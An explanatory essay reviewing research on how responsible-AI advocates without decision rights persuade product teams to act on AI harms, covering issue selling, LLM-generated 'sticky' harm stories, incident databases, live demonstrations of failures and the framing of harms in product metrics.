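# Persuading product teams to act on AI harms without the authority to require it

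## People asked to prevent AI harm who do not decide what ships

Responsible AI (RAI) is the technology industry's name for work on the harms of AI systems, such as unfair treatment of some groups, unsafe output, loss of privacy and decisions that nobody can explain. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), a research review, dates the start of most technology companies' active engagement with RAI to 2018. Companies have since written principles, adopted testing tools and hired specialists, but the people who run products still generally decide what to release.

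An advocate is someone who works to prevent harm from an AI product, either because their company expects it or on their own initiative, but who lacks decision rights, the recognised power to approve, change, delay or stop a product. Advocates can find faults and propose mitigations, which are changes to the product that make a harm rarer or less severe, but someone else decides whether to build them.

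Some people have preventing AI harm in their job description, including fairness researchers, policy analysts, the staff of central responsible AI programmes and, before them, the "ethics owners" some companies appointed in the late 2010s. Others volunteer to train or advise product teams on top of their ordinary duties. Many are engineers, designers or product managers who object when something in their own project looks wrong. Few studied the subject at university. For *Learning about Responsible AI On-The-Job*, Madaio, Kapania and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 practitioners and 24 people who had developed responsible AI training, at 16 organisations. Most had learned at work, by searching company repositories, reading research papers and following people on social media. Some of those who had developed training were engineers or managers who had started explaining the subject to colleagues.

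In *Who Speaks for Ethics?*, Olson, Fischer and colleagues (2025) surveyed 217 software practitioners inside and outside AI. Women, disabled people, and Black, Indigenous and other respondents of colour reported ethical concerns more often than other respondents and felt more able to act on them, though practitioners in general often lacked support. The two largest groups in the sample were white men from the Global North (62 people) and Black women from the Global South (61), so the effects of gender and race are hard to separate from those of region.

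Research from before 2023 mostly describes individuals improvising. In later studies, Deng and colleagues find specialised roles, such as responsible AI (RAI) engineers and AI ethics specialists, and standing procedures for testing and documentation. But practitioners still describe severely understaffed RAI teams at companies that assign engineers to core model development first.

### How a product team decides

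A product team consists of the engineers, designers and product manager who build a product and answer for its deadlines and results. Company leaders set targets for a quarter or a year, often as objectives and key results (OKRs), which pair a written aim with numbers that show whether the team has reached it. The product manager turns the targets into a ranked list of work, and the team takes items from the top in cycles of a few weeks. *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2021) lists this way of working among the obstacles to responsible AI, because it favours releasing a minimal version quickly while company incentives favour revenue.

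When a change is ready, the team often runs an A/B test, which gives the new version to randomly chosen users and compares them with users who keep the old one on the numbers the team cares about. If the target number rises and no other number on the dashboard falls, the change usually ships. A/B tests are better at detecting effects on everyone than effects on a few people. Suppose a tool for drafting customer-service replies is curt with people whose English is weak, who make up 4 per cent of customers. If satisfaction falls by 10 points among them and stays level among everyone else, the average falls by 0.04 × 10, or 0.4 points. A team that watches the average could easily mistake that for noise and ship the tool if it saves the company time.

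Marketing plans, contracts and other teams' work may depend on the launch date, so the time an evaluation takes has to come out of other work. Deng and colleagues report that RAI staff often have to work within timelines and budgets set by model developers or feature teams, which leave only enough time for a superficial check. Some companies have added a release review, which a product must pass before it reaches users. A problem is launch-blocking when the company's rules require the team to fix it before release. Such a review gives an advocate some influence over the outcome, at least for the harms the rules cover.

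Product managers make the final call on most daily questions. For *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, Smith, Luka and colleagues (2025) interviewed 25 product managers about generative AI and surveyed 303 people in product management. The product managers described themselves as guardrails rather than gatekeepers, holding the team to standards that people above them had set. Earlier research had portrayed them as gatekeepers because they control priorities and allocate resources, and the ethics staff in a 2023 study by Ali and colleagues spent much of their time negotiating with them. Product managers could run a team review or set safeguards for personal data on their own initiative, but they needed the organisation's backing for an audit or a delayed launch.

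An advocate who wins over the product manager may still have to win over the manager's superiors. Participants in a workshop that Rakova and colleagues held at a machine-learning conference recommended changing the rules instead, including by giving people at every level of a company the ability to veto.

### How advocates work

For *RAI Advocacy*, Duran, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2025) interviewed 22 self-described advocates of responsible AI in the United States and Canada, 16 of them at one large technology company where two of the researchers also worked. Eight had responsible AI in their job description, six more trained or advised product teams as volunteers, and the other eight raised issues as they came across them. Nearly half of the 22 worked in product management. The interviews lasted 54 minutes on average and covered how people had argued their case, what resistance they had met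 and what they would advise others to do. The researchers identified 21 strategies in 184 interview excerpts, merged them into 14 and matched these to five obstacles. Two obstacles concern buy-in, or persuading colleagues that the work matters, and the other three concern facilitating the work once colleagues agree that it does.

The most basic obstacle to buy-in is that colleagues are unaware of responsible AI (RAI). Advocates speak up in meetings when the topic under discussion carries a risk; one described the job as raising a hand. They also cite examples, often embarrassing ones from the company's own past, and offer to help the next team avoid the same mistake. Some draw on their own lives. One who grew up in East Africa noticed cultural gaps that colleagues overlooked, and used that experience in starting a team on globally inclusive data. Advocates also build an audience and adapt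 to it. If an executive responds to customer feedback, the advocate finds out who usually presents it and gets RAI questions into those sessions. Another advocate borrowed a management scale, "crawl, walk, run", and showed executives a table of fifty rows, all red and all at "crawl". The executives wanted to get to "walk", and the advocate had a timeline and a staffing request ready.

Personal examples carry a risk. The advocate from East Africa once prepared a presentation with managers whose main argument was that customers cared about the issue. The executive who heard it took it as an accusation that the company's technology was racist, and rejected the premise.

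Other colleagues accept RAI in general but don't see how it applies to their feature. Advocates respond by showing its business value, for example by arguing that users notice the care behind a product and that this sets it apart from competitors. They also rely on existing policy, and one cited a review committee's minimum bar for shipping a product. Finally, they appeal to values the team already holds, especially privacy and security. One told a team that its decision to keep AI away from confidential emails was already an RAI mitigation. Policy is the closest of these strategies to authority, and many advocates avoided invoking it directly when they had another option. One compared it to a hammer and preferred to use it lightly, with no more force than needed.

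Teams often see advocates as opponents who will slow them down. Advocates use four strategies to deal with this. They present themselves as partners, telling a new team that they have come to help it ship. They stress shared goals, such as lasting customer relationships. Some stop saying "responsible AI" and talk about good user experience instead. Others use what the researchers call systems thinking, asking the team to picture the product a year from now, imagine three things happening, and work out how to make them less likely.

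When nobody is sure whether a feature has a problem, advocates bring in people with different expertise. One user-experience researcher, for example, had a group document a system's harms together. Advocates also put what they learn into a concrete, focused format. They might spend an afternoon writing a page for one team, rather than a company-wide guide that would only raise more questions, or make a short slide deck that a manager can show to more senior staff. Numbers helped too, because they let a team report a reduction in harm instead of pointing to a disaster that never happened. But some advocates felt that metrics depersonalise harm, and one had a boss who wanted to know how much carbon a research proposal would remove.

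The remaining obstacle is uncertainty about how to address a known problem. Advocates facing it settle for incremental wins, which one called "the next best thing". They also turn to networks of colleagues for advice and sometimes for budget. At one company, an existing community of practice helped teams work through the responsible AI processes together when generative features began to ship.

This work wears people out. One participant described being drained first by the planning, usually done as a volunteer, then by the advocacy, and then by asking for resources and repeatedly being refused. Others took setbacks personally because passion had brought them to the work. One said that leaders professed to love responsible AI but left it out of the OKRs and gave it little recognition. None of the 22 participants had formal training in negotiation. Several doubted that they could keep going,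 and one now spent most of their available time on colleagues who already cared. That is a sensible way to last in the job, but it leaves the least interested teams alone.

Duran and colleagues grouped the strategies by obstacle. Grouping them by technique gives a different picture.

| Technique | Strategies |
|---|---|
| Making a harm concrete | Real and personal examples; systems thinking |
| Putting the problem in terms the team already uses | Adapting to the audience; business value; existing policies; existing beliefs and values; shared goals; dropping the RAI vocabulary |
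| Specifying a fix the team can adopt | Incremental wins; concrete, focused formats |
| Groundwork for any of these | Speaking up at the right time; a tone of partnership; collaborative input; networks |

Some entries could fit in more than one row. A one-page document can describe either a harm or a remedy, and a policy that blocks a launch works because of the power behind it, even when the advocate raises it politely. Still, the advocates said much more about translation than about what exactly they had asked a team to build, perhaps partly because the study was about communication.

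### Issue selling

Management researchers call this kind of persuasion issue selling, which is the effort by people lower in an organisation to get their superiors to attend to a problem and understand it in a particular way. Jane Dutton and Susan Ashford developed the idea in 1993, on the premise that no issue is important in itself. Top managers cannot look at everything, so what a company acts on depends partly on which issues its employees raise and how they raise them.

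MIT Sloan Management Review's *Issue Selling in the Organization* summarises an August 2001 study in which 42 mid-level managers at a non-profit hospital recalled successful and failed attempts to sell an issue. Their moves fell into three categories. Packaging is how the seller presents an issue, for instance with the logic of a business plan or by tying it to another goal. Involvement means drawing in peers and superiors. Process covers preparation, formal channels and timing. The AI advocates' strategies fit these categories fairly well, and little about them seems specific to AI. The table of fifty red rows is packaging, the community of practice is involvement, and raising a hand at the right moment is process.

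In *Reading the wind*, Dutton, Ashford and colleagues (1997) asked what middle managers consider before they raise an issue. The managers most often named top management's willingness to listen and a supportive culture as signs of a favourable setting. By that standard, an advocate whose leaders praise responsible AI but leave it out of the OKRs is in a doubtful setting, however good the pitch.

*Developing Issue-Selling Effectiveness over Time* draws on six years of material from a high-tech manufacturer, where a group of employees worked to bring environmental considerations into the design of new manufacturing processes. The group gradually built up assets it could use, and its members adjusted their moves based on earlier attempts. It may therefore be a mistake to judge an advocate by a single meeting.

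Unlike Dutton and Ashford's sellers, who typically try to persuade top management, AI advocates also have to persuade their peers on product teams. Those peers have their own deadlines, and may fully agree with an advocate but still give the work the lowest priority.

### How good the evidence is

Most of what researchers know about advocates comes from asking them. Deng and colleagues reviewed 161 empirical studies of industry practitioners, published between 2019 and August 2025. Of these, 106 relied mainly on interviews, with 27 participants on average. Another 28 used surveys and 26 used workshops, with some overlap. Three used contextual inquiry, in which researchers observe and question people as they work, and only two ran controlled experiments. These studies are good evidence of what practitioners believe about persuasion, but they can't reliably show whether a given argument changes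 a product.

The study by Duran and colleagues has the same weakness. Its participants described their own efforts, and the researchers did not interview the people those efforts were aimed at, so the study reports 14 strategies advocates use but does not measure how often they succeed. Most participants worked for a single company. The six who worked elsewhere described very similar troubles, which is somewhat reassuring, but the researchers found them through other participants' recommendations, which tends to turn up like-minded people. The researchers also thought US policy was friendlier to responsible AI when they conducted the interviews.

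More than 120 of the 161 studies report that companies often put responsible AI work behind other AI development. This figure doesn't estimate how often that happens, because it counts papers that mention the problem, and many of them recruited people who do responsible AI work and feel its neglect. Practitioners made this complaint in 2019 and were still making it in 2025, after awareness had risen and companies had created dedicated roles.

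The research also has gaps in coverage. About 80 per cent of the studies included participants from the United States, and only nine included anyone from Asia. Most of the studies concern predictive systems that predate the spread of generative AI. Deng and colleagues say researchers still need to study the companies building the most capable models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, because speed and high stakes may produce different dynamics there.

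Their review also gathers four motivators that practitioners use, or think they could use, to win support from teams and leaders:

- **Less effort.** Tools and processes that fit the team's existing workflow and need little extra expertise.
- **Long-term profit and reputation.** Customer trust, a stronger brand and lower legal risk later on.
- **Demand from customers and users.** At some companies, work on explaining AI decisions gained ground once customers visibly wanted it.
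- **Regulation.** Both rules already in force and rules that companies expect.

Several of the reviewed studies warn that relying too heavily on the profit argument can turn responsible AI (RAI) into a branding exercise. None of the listed arguments is about the harm itself. Profit, demand and regulation all put the problem in terms a company already uses, while the promise of less effort goes with offering a ready-made fix. Practitioners may care because of the harm but use other arguments when they need other people to care.

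There are broadly four views of how an advocate should get a product team to act on a harm. The first is that a team acts once it sees its own product hurting a particular person, so the advocate should show it that harm. The second is that a team acts when the harm is presented as a kind of problem it already handles, in words and numbers it already uses. The third is that teams mostly lack a usable remedy, so the advocate should bring a mitigation described in enough detail to build, test and undo. The fourth is that persuasion cannot replace authority, and that a harm that is expensive to fix will go unrepaired unless someone with the authority to decide is held accountable for it.

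## First view: show the team the harm in its own product

On this view, product teams turn down a concern because they think the harm has nothing to do with them, not because they have weighed it and decided to accept it. They think this because the harm sounds abstract or because every example they have heard comes from someone else's product. More principles and templates won't change their minds, but seeing the harm in their own product might.

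*I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (Nahar, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a technology organisation where teams reacted this way. The researchers had gone in to improve its templates, checklists and audits for responsible AI (RAI). Between April and November 2023 they sat in on 15 meetings and working sessions, about 22 hours in all, and held seven interviews and informal conversations.

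The organisation already had a governance team that wrote templates and training modules, coached data scientists one to one and followed up on their progress. The data scientists did the minimum, and only when a manager asked. One skipped the fairness and validation sections of a design template but filled in the data sources section, which she needed anyway. A developer said she would use the RAI assessment template only if the organisation made it mandatory. Another team completed the template retroactively to show clients that it had complied. After several project meetings, the researchers asked a data scientist what concerns the project raised, and the data scientist immediately replied that "there are no responsible AI concerns for this project."

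The researchers suspect that news coverage is partly to blame, because most of the famous cases involve race or gender. A team whose product doesn't sort people by either may assume it has nothing to check, and overlook privacy, safety and bias against other groups. The researchers call such colleagues non-champions, meaning practitioners with no prior motivation or formal role in responsible AI.

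The researchers studied only one organisation and relied on notes because they could not record. Still, a lack of guidance can't explain what they saw, though a lack of time might. The teams treated RAI as minor compared with client deadlines, and a data scientist under that pressure has a good reason to say "no concerns" whatever they believe. A vivid example would help convince someone who doubts the harm, but it would do much less to relieve the deadline pressure.

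### What makes a harm story stick

A harm story is a short account, real or invented, of how a particular system hurts a particular person. Nahar and colleagues open their paper with one that a language model wrote. David is the only employee who uses his building's accessibility elevator. His company installs an AI system to schedule maintenance, and the system keeps postponing repairs to David's elevator in favour of the main ones because so few people ride it. He complains, but the system has marked the elevator as low priority. During the annual shareholder meeting, the elevator breaks down and traps him for hours. His post about it goes viral, local television reports it, and an investigation under US disability law finds the same neglect across dozens of buildings. The company faces millions in fines, settlements and repairs.

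The researchers call this a sticky story, after *Made to Stick*, a book by Chip and Dan Heath on what makes ideas memorable. They hoped for more than a moment's attention. Transformative learning theory, which comes from adult education, holds that people revise a settled belief when they meet a case that doesn't fit it and feel uncomfortable enough to examine why. Someone who thinks that only hiring and policing tools discriminate has to make sense of the elevator somehow. The researchers settled on five qualities, each with a reason from psychology or communication research:

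- Concrete: the story names a person, a place and something the system visibly does. People remember information better when they can picture it.
- Severe: the harm is serious enough to demand a response. People judge a risk partly by how strongly they feel about the outcome.
- Surprising: the team has not already heard of the harm and dismissed it. Unexpected things draw attention, and few people think about discrimination when they schedule elevator repairs.
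- Relevant: the story concerns the team's own system. People think harder about a message that bears on their work.
- Diverse: the stories, taken together, cover different people, harms and system behaviour, which keeps the team from fixing on one example or stereotype.

### How the pipeline writes a story

When the researchers asked a language model for such stories in a single prompt, it tended to return generic ones about race and gender. They therefore split the job into eight steps, most of which use GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The user first describes the system, its purpose and a typical use. For the elevator story, this would be a tool that decides when a company's elevators need servicing. The steps are as follows:

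1. The researchers fix the types of harm in advance, using published classifications and Microsoft's RAI impact assessment guide. The types include unequal access to opportunities, reinforcement of biases, cultural misrepresentation and the erasure of minorities.
2. The model lists the people the system affects, directly or indirectly, including some a team would probably overlook. For a film recommender, viewers are obvious, but producers whose films never surface are less so. David would be an overlooked user, since he depends on an elevator that nobody else rides.
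3. The model adds characteristics such as age, gender or ethnicity. In David's case, the one that matters is a disability.
4. The model writes a first story for every combination of harm and affected person.
5. The model writes the stories again, with the first drafts as examples of what to avoid. This pushes it away from the most predictable plots.
6. A program converts each story into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, sorts the stories into ten clusters and samples from the five smallest. A story with few neighbours is more likely to be unusual.
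7. One model revises each story to make it more concrete and more severe, and a second model checks the result. They repeat this up to three times.
8. The model picks the two stories with the gravest and most widespread harm.

The grid in step 4 follows AHA!, a 2023 tool by Buçinca and colleagues that generated examples of harm for the groups an AI system might affect. AHA! was designed to cover possible harms broadly, whereas Nahar and colleagues wanted two persuasive stories, which they built into a copy of Microsoft's assessment form. The pipeline typically takes three to four minutes, so it runs in the background while the user fills in the earlier pages. Users can request up to three more stories.

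The push for severity makes the elevator story less plausible. In the first half, a rarely used elevator slips down the repair list, which could easily happen. The second half adds a viral post, a government investigation and a scandal across dozens of buildings, and most of it concerns the company's losses rather than David's. So even the researchers' showcase example of making a harm concrete contains a business argument.

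To test whether the pipeline produced stories with the five qualities, the researchers used it to generate 120 sticky stories about 15 applications, such as voice assistants and email monitoring. They compared these with 120 ordinary stories of similar length, each generated from a single prompt. GPT-4o gave every story a yes or no on each of four qualities. For the fifth, diversity, the researchers measured how much the story titles differed in meaning.

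| | Sticky stories | Ordinary stories |
|---|---|---|
| Concrete | 100% | 1.7% |
| Severe | 99.2% | 68.3% |
| Surprising | 78.3% | 35.4% |
| Relevant | 89.2% | 97.9% |
| Diversity (higher is more varied) | 0.156 | 0.098 |
| Time to generate | 50 seconds | 9 seconds |

The result for concreteness is partly guaranteed, because the pipeline revises a story until a model rates it as concrete. A researcher rated 30 further stories, and the ratings closely matched GPT-4o's on everything except severity. GPT-4o scored the ordinary stories too high on severity, so the true gap in severity is probably wider than the table shows.

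About one in nine sticky stories failed on relevance, compared with one in fifty ordinary stories. The researchers attribute this to plots too dramatic to relate to. The loss is small, but it is awkward because these stories are meant to overcome objections about relevance, and a team that receives only two of them may not be patient with a bad one.

### The trial with 29 practitioners

Nahar and colleagues then tried the stories on people who build machine-learning systems. People who don't care about RAI rarely volunteer for studies of it, so the researchers advertised a study of machine-learning evaluation in general and used a survey to screen out applicants with a strong interest in RAI. They recruited 31 people from 291 responses, but a fault in the tool spoiled the data from two. Five of the remaining 29 turned out to be champions despite the screening.

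Each participant completed two tasks from the Microsoft form about a project of their own, thinking aloud while a researcher watched. One task was about how the system allocates resources and opportunities, and the other was about output that stereotypes, demeans or erases people. The researchers randomized the order of the topics, but everyone did their first task without stories. For the second, each person was randomly given either two ordinary stories or two sticky ones. The table shows averages per person, and for the second task its category rows count only categories the participant had not used in the first.

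| | Ordinary group, no stories | Ordinary group, with stories | Sticky group, no stories | Sticky group, with stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes spent | 7.5 | 8.3 | 5.4 | 16.6 |
| Harms listed | 1.46 | 1.31 | 1.31 | 2.31 |
| Categories of harm | 1.23 | 0.31 new | 0.81 | 1.38 new |
| Subcategories of harm | 1.38 | 0.54 new | 1.06 | 1.88 new |

On the second task, people with sticky stories spent twice as long as people with ordinary ones and found about four and a half times as many new categories of harm. The researchers say in their introduction that people with sticky stories spent ten times as long, which doesn't match their results. The counts behind the ratios are also small. The averages imply groups of 13 and 16 people, so the ordinary group found about 4 new categories in total and the sticky group about 22.

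Before anyone had seen a story, the people who would later receive sticky stories spent about two minutes less on the first task than the other group (p = 0.047), which makes their later increase look steeper. But the gap on the second task remained large after the researchers adjusted for this and for task order, experience and earlier attitudes to RAI (p < 0.001).

The recordings suggest that people spent the extra minutes thinking. Of the 17 people who expressed surprise or enthusiasm, 15 had sticky stories. Only people with sticky stories questioned their own assumptions or went back and revised their views. The people who skimmed, or tried to copy a story into the form as an answer, all had ordinary stories. One of them asked whether they could just copy and paste the most relevant scenario. The five champions worked hard with either kind of story, so a tool tested only on enthusiastic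 volunteers could look more useful than it would be to the rest of a team.

One participant who worked on code generation began by saying of responsible AI, "I don't really believe in it, to be honest." They called racial bias in predicting reoffending the "cliché example" and said it had nothing to do with their field. They spent two minutes on the first task and listed no harms. They also found a sticky story "very implausible," but while arguing against it they conceded that a code generator could work worse on code from non-English-speaking developers. Other participants rejected a story's plot and then named a more realistic problem in their own project. A story can apparently be useful without convincing people, if it prompts them to look for harms in their own product.

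In the version of their paper accepted for the CHI conference on human-computer interaction, Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2026) report that they wrote to all 29 participants two months later. Nine replied, six who had been given sticky stories and three who had been given ordinary ones. In the sticky group, one said they had recruited more diverse people for data collection, and another said they had adopted stricter labelling standards. The sceptic from code generation reported thorough safety checks on data before training. In the ordinary group, one had a vague intention to use AI more responsibly, one had plans but had not yet acted on them, and one had changed nothing. The answers are encouraging, but nobody checked them, and people who had acted had more reason to reply than people who hadn't.

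The trial can't show how much a story helps compared with none, because the task without stories always came first and people may have been warmed up or tired by the second. This doesn't undermine the comparison between the two kinds of story, since both groups followed the same order. But the sticky stories were more concrete, more severe and more surprising all at once, so it is hard to tell which quality made the difference. An advocate writing one by hand would want to know which to work on.

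A bigger problem is that the researchers measured time spent and the number of kinds of harm listed, rather than changes to a product. Time can reflect confusion, and someone who lists many kinds of harm may think less about each. The participants also worked alone for about an hour, with a researcher present, and none had to drop a feature or delay a launch in front of colleagues. Psychologists have studied separately whether vivid examples change decisions as well as attention.

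In the CHI version, Nahar and colleagues add several warnings about using the stories at work. People may grow numb to extreme plots they see often. Dramatic cases can hide slow, cumulative harms, and a language model may reproduce stereotypes about the people it portrays. The extra time is also a drawback in companies that reward speed. The researchers recommend pairing each story with a concrete "what now?" option, so a team that accepts the problem has a way to act on it.

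A related experiment gives some support to the finding that stories widen the range of harms people notice. In *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) were concerned that tools which list harms automatically discourage people from thinking for themselves. Their system instead writes a scene and leaves readers to work out the harms. A language model plays the people involved, such as a doctor and a patient, and simulates how the AI product and the surroundings respond. It then condenses the log into five sentences. Participants who read the stories spread their answers fairly evenly across 17 types of harm. Among those who didn't read them, 79.1 per cent of answers concerned privacy and well-being. A wider spread isn't always a better assessment, though. Privacy may well be the main risk of a stress monitor, and a team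 with a week to spare should probably start there.

### A file of other companies' failures

An advocate can also use real examples of what has gone wrong elsewhere instead of inventing them. Wang, Datta and Dickerson (2024), in *Strategies for Increasing Corporate Responsible AI Prioritization*, interviewed 16 people from 13 companies between July and September 2023 about what had led companies to put more into responsible AI. Ten were scientists or engineers, four were managers or executives, and two worked in product. All of them had observed or influenced how their company set its responsible AI priorities.

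Every participant named publicity, especially the fear of bad press, as a major motive. Six said it was useful to have a ready list of other companies' public failures, and one said "the most effective thing was pointing to failures of other companies." Another used such cases to show that things can go wrong even when a company believes it is in control. A few mentioned the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm and near-harm from AI systems.

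*The AI Incident Database as an Educational Tool to Raise Awareness* (2023), a classroom study, explains that such a collection helps because practitioners who don't know about past harms fail to imagine similar ones in new uses. General lists of harms, such as discrimination or surveillance, may be too broad to make someone think of a specific consequence they have never seen. A documented case describes a specific consequence that nobody can dismiss as impossible.

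One participant in the study by Wang and colleagues said that the more bad press a problem gets, the more likely someone is to sue. Even a weak lawsuit can do damage if it reaches discovery, when each side must hand over documents, some of which may be embarrassing. Good press had much less influence. The only notable example was a public ethics award that one organisation felt it had to live up to.

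But the fear of publicity can also silence a company. One participant's employer was working on RAI but wouldn't talk about it publicly or implement anything that would make the work visible, because it feared that journalists would find fault if it claimed to be responsible. An advocate who relies on frightening headlines may therefore get approval for mitigations the public won't see, such as a correction to the training data, but not for visible ones, such as a notice telling users about the system's weaknesses.

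These interviews seem to contradict the observations from Nahar's partner organisation, where data scientists had heard the famous cases and dismissed them. The audience may explain the difference. Wang and colleagues asked about company priorities, and an executive who answers for the company's reputation can easily picture its name in a similar headline. A data scientist responsible for a single model, such as a demand forecast, has little reason to connect it with a biased hiring tool. The interviews also focused on past successes, so they were more likely to capture the times when a cautionary tale worked.

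The choice of case matters a great deal with a product team, and researchers have built tools to help with it. *Farsight* (2024) describes a sidebar for developers trying out prompts for a new AI application. The sidebar shows them real incidents related to what their prompt does. It also uses a language model to suggest intended uses, high-stakes uses and misuses of the application, and the harms that could follow.

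Farsight finds incidents by comparing the text of the report with that of the prompt, but similarly worded descriptions can involve different risks. *RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) therefore also compares products and incidents on eight attributes, including the technology, field of use, scale and users. It scores 2,034 past incidents by adding a weight for each matching attribute and another for similar wording, then shows the user the five with the highest totals. For an email marketing tool, it returned a case in which researchers used ChatGPT to write convincing phishing emails, while a search based on wording alone returned one in which Amazon's Alexa suggested a dangerous physical challenge.

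GPT-4o preferred the incidents from RiskLens to those from the wording search in 212 of 246 comparisons. This result is not fully independent, because GPT-4o also supplied the relevance ratings used to train the ranking. Human checkers agreed with GPT-4o 86 per cent of the time on 50 of the pairs, but they were two of the paper's own authors.

Tang and colleagues also had 21 people, mainly graduate students and researchers, draw up a plan for assessing a product's risks, use RiskLens and then revise the plan. The participants rated their revised plans higher on all 11 scales. One said that their first judgement had been a gut feeling and that the incident reports made it "more defensible", which is useful to an advocate in a meeting. The study had no control group, so some of the improvement may have come from spending more time on the plan.

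One participant complained that a generated scenario had drifted from the real incident behind it. Another pointed out that a case about missing consent doesn't apply to a company that already obtains it. A closely matched incident can thus give a team new and better reasons for saying "not us". Tang and colleagues argue that the exercise is still useful, because a team that rules out an incident by naming the safeguard that would prevent it has learned something about its own product. This is true if the team checks that the safeguard works.

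### Reproducing the failure live

An advocate with access to the product can run it in front of the team on an input that brings out the harm. A failure the team has just watched in its own system is much harder to dismiss than an invented story, which it can call far-fetched, or a real incident, which it can call someone else's problem.

In the earlier example, a customer-service tool writes curt replies to people whose English is weak. The advocate finds a real complaint, removes the personal details and writes one version in fluent English and another in halting English, keeping the facts the same. The advocate then shows the team the tool's two replies side by side. A generative model can answer the same message differently each time, so the advocate runs each version perhaps 20 times and counts the curt replies. Someone on the team should supply the next complaint, in case colleagues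 suspect that the advocate has picked the only one that fails. The advocate also records the inputs, settings and model version so that an engineer can repeat the test later and see whether a mitigation has worked.

None of the studies above tested this technique. It isn't among the 14 strategies that Duran and colleagues identified, and Nahar and colleagues compared invented stories only with other invented stories. The case for it rests on the qualities it has by design. A live failure is concrete and highly relevant, and it avoids the doubts that some readers had about the plausibility of sticky stories. But it often lacks severity. The team sees a rude email, but not the customer who reads it, gives up on a refund and can't pay a bill that month. A short harm story, preferably based on a real complaint, can show those consequences.

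Live demonstration also works better when a single output is visibly wrong. David's elevator would be difficult to demonstrate, because each decision to repair a busier elevator first looks sensible and the neglect builds up over months. An advocate would have to run the scheduler on a year of past maintenance records and count the days each elevator spent out of service. That takes more work and access than typing in a complaint, and many advocates would need the team's help.

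Stories and demonstrations can also work in sequence. The sceptic in the trial eventually conceded that a code generator might perform worse for developers who don't work in English. Someone could test this by giving the tool the same programming tasks with comments and variable names in English and then in another language. If the results differ, the team can see a failure in its own product, and if they don't, it has a good reason to drop the concern.

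## Second view: state the problem in terms the team already uses

A team that has watched its own product fail still has to decide how to prioritize the fix. Other work on its list comes with an expected gain in revenue, a count of complaints or a contract deadline. A harm with none of these is hard to compare with that work and tends to move down the list. According to the second view, a team can act only on a problem it understands and can weigh against its goals, so the advocate should supply the numbers and terms needed to compare them.

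*Minimum Viable Ethics* (Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer, 2024) describes how advocates tried to do this. Between February and July 2023, Ahlawat interviewed 26 people in the United States who worked on AI ethics at eight technology companies, or had done so in the previous three years. Half worked at social media companies and half at companies that sell software to other businesses. The researchers asked whether these advocates could make their methods routine and, separately, whether products changed as a result. Participants had a lot to say about finding and measuring problems, but many admitted they knew little about what product teams then decided. Ten said that product leaders saw their concerns as hypothetical. One said that an ethics argument never sounds like a promise to "contribute 20% to our main goal metric by the end of Q3."

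To put a harm into a team's terms, the advocate has to simplify the technical content until the team can follow it. The advocate also has to choose a frame, the kind of problem the harm is presented as, such as a legal risk or a quality defect. Either step can fail even if the other succeeds. A team may understand a chart but see no reason to act on it, or it may hear from a lawyer that it must act but not know which part of the product is at fault.

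### Simplifying the measurements

An engineer interviewed by Ahlawat and colleagues measured fairness at a global company that could split its users into hundreds of subgroups. Nobody could quickly tell from that many results which of two models was better, so the engineer's team looked for ways to summarize them. One option was to measure the variance of performance across subgroups, which is low when a model performs about equally well for all of them. Another was to identify outliers, the subgroups whose results were far from the rest.

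Another engineer worked on a tool that reported fairness, performance and robustness to model builders. The engineer changed the displays to make them easier to interpret, based on user studies of similar tools. Some measurements worked well as bar charts, while others worked better as exact percentages that model builders could examine in more detail.

A simpler metric can also help when data is missing. Many companies don't know their users' race or can't use the information. The ethics team at one social media company instead measured how much individual users' experiences differed, and expected that narrowing those differences would also narrow the gaps between demographic groups. That seems likely, but the team couldn't confirm it without demographic data. Other participants used language, region or postcode as a stand-in for the missing data.

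Some teams added fairness or toxicity metrics to their company's A/B testing platform, where engineers saw them beside the business metrics for every change. This is about as far as simplification can go, because the harm appears on the screen the team already uses to make decisions. But one participant whose team had done this said that "getting it included is one thing, having people take action on it is another." Ahlawat and colleagues recommend counting how often a change goes ahead despite pushing a bias metric past its threshold. That count would be better evidence of the metric's value than another round of interviews.

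Simple tools can also mislead. Ahlawat and colleagues cite earlier research in which practitioners misread tools that explain a model's behaviour and relied on them too heavily. Other practitioners changed their systems to fit whatever metrics a fairness toolkit offered.

### An invented example: one assistant, five languages

Suppose a company runs a customer-support assistant that handles 10 million requests a week in five languages. All the figures here are invented.

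| Language | Share of requests | Success rate | Failures a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 95% | 300,000 |
| B | 20% | 94% | 120,000 |
| C | 10% | 93% | 70,000 |
| D | 6% | 92% | 48,000 |
| E | 4% | 71% | 116,000 |

Weighting each success rate by its share of requests gives an average of 0.60 × 95 + 0.20 × 94 + 0.10 × 93 + 0.06 × 92 + 0.04 × 71, or about 93.5 per cent. A product manager who sees only this figure would probably conclude that the assistant works well. An advocate proposes a mitigation that would raise the success rate for language E from 71 to 91 per cent.

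| Summary metric | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted average | 93.5% | 94.3% |
| Gap between best and worst language | 24 points | 4 points |
| Standard deviation across languages | 9.1 points | 1.4 points |
| Failures a week | 654,000 | 574,000 |

The 20-point gain in language E raises the average by only 0.8 points, because language E makes up 4 per cent of requests (0.04 × 20 = 0.8). The same change prevents 80,000 failures a week. Both figures are correct, but the first makes the mitigation look trivial and the second makes it look urgent.

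Raising language A from 95 to about 96.3 per cent would also add 0.8 points to the average and prevent 80,000 failures, so neither figure shows who benefits. The two repairs differ in the failure rate they address. The assistant fails people who write in language E 29 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent for people who write in language A. An advocate needs the gap between those rates to argue that the product treats people unequally, and the number of failures to argue about cost.

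The average can improve as the problem gets worse. If half the people who write in language E stopped using the assistant and new users of language A replaced them, the average would rise by about half a point, even though the assistant served nobody better.

The gap doesn't reflect how many requests fail. It would still be 24 points if language E made up only 0.04 per cent of requests and the mitigation would prevent only 800 failures a week. The gap can also shrink when service gets worse. If an update cut language A's success rate from 95 to 90 per cent, language B would become the best served and the gap would narrow by a point, but the company would have 300,000 more failures a week. The standard deviation uses all five results instead of two, but it doesn't show which language is served worst, and few product managers have an intuitive sense of what 9.1 means.

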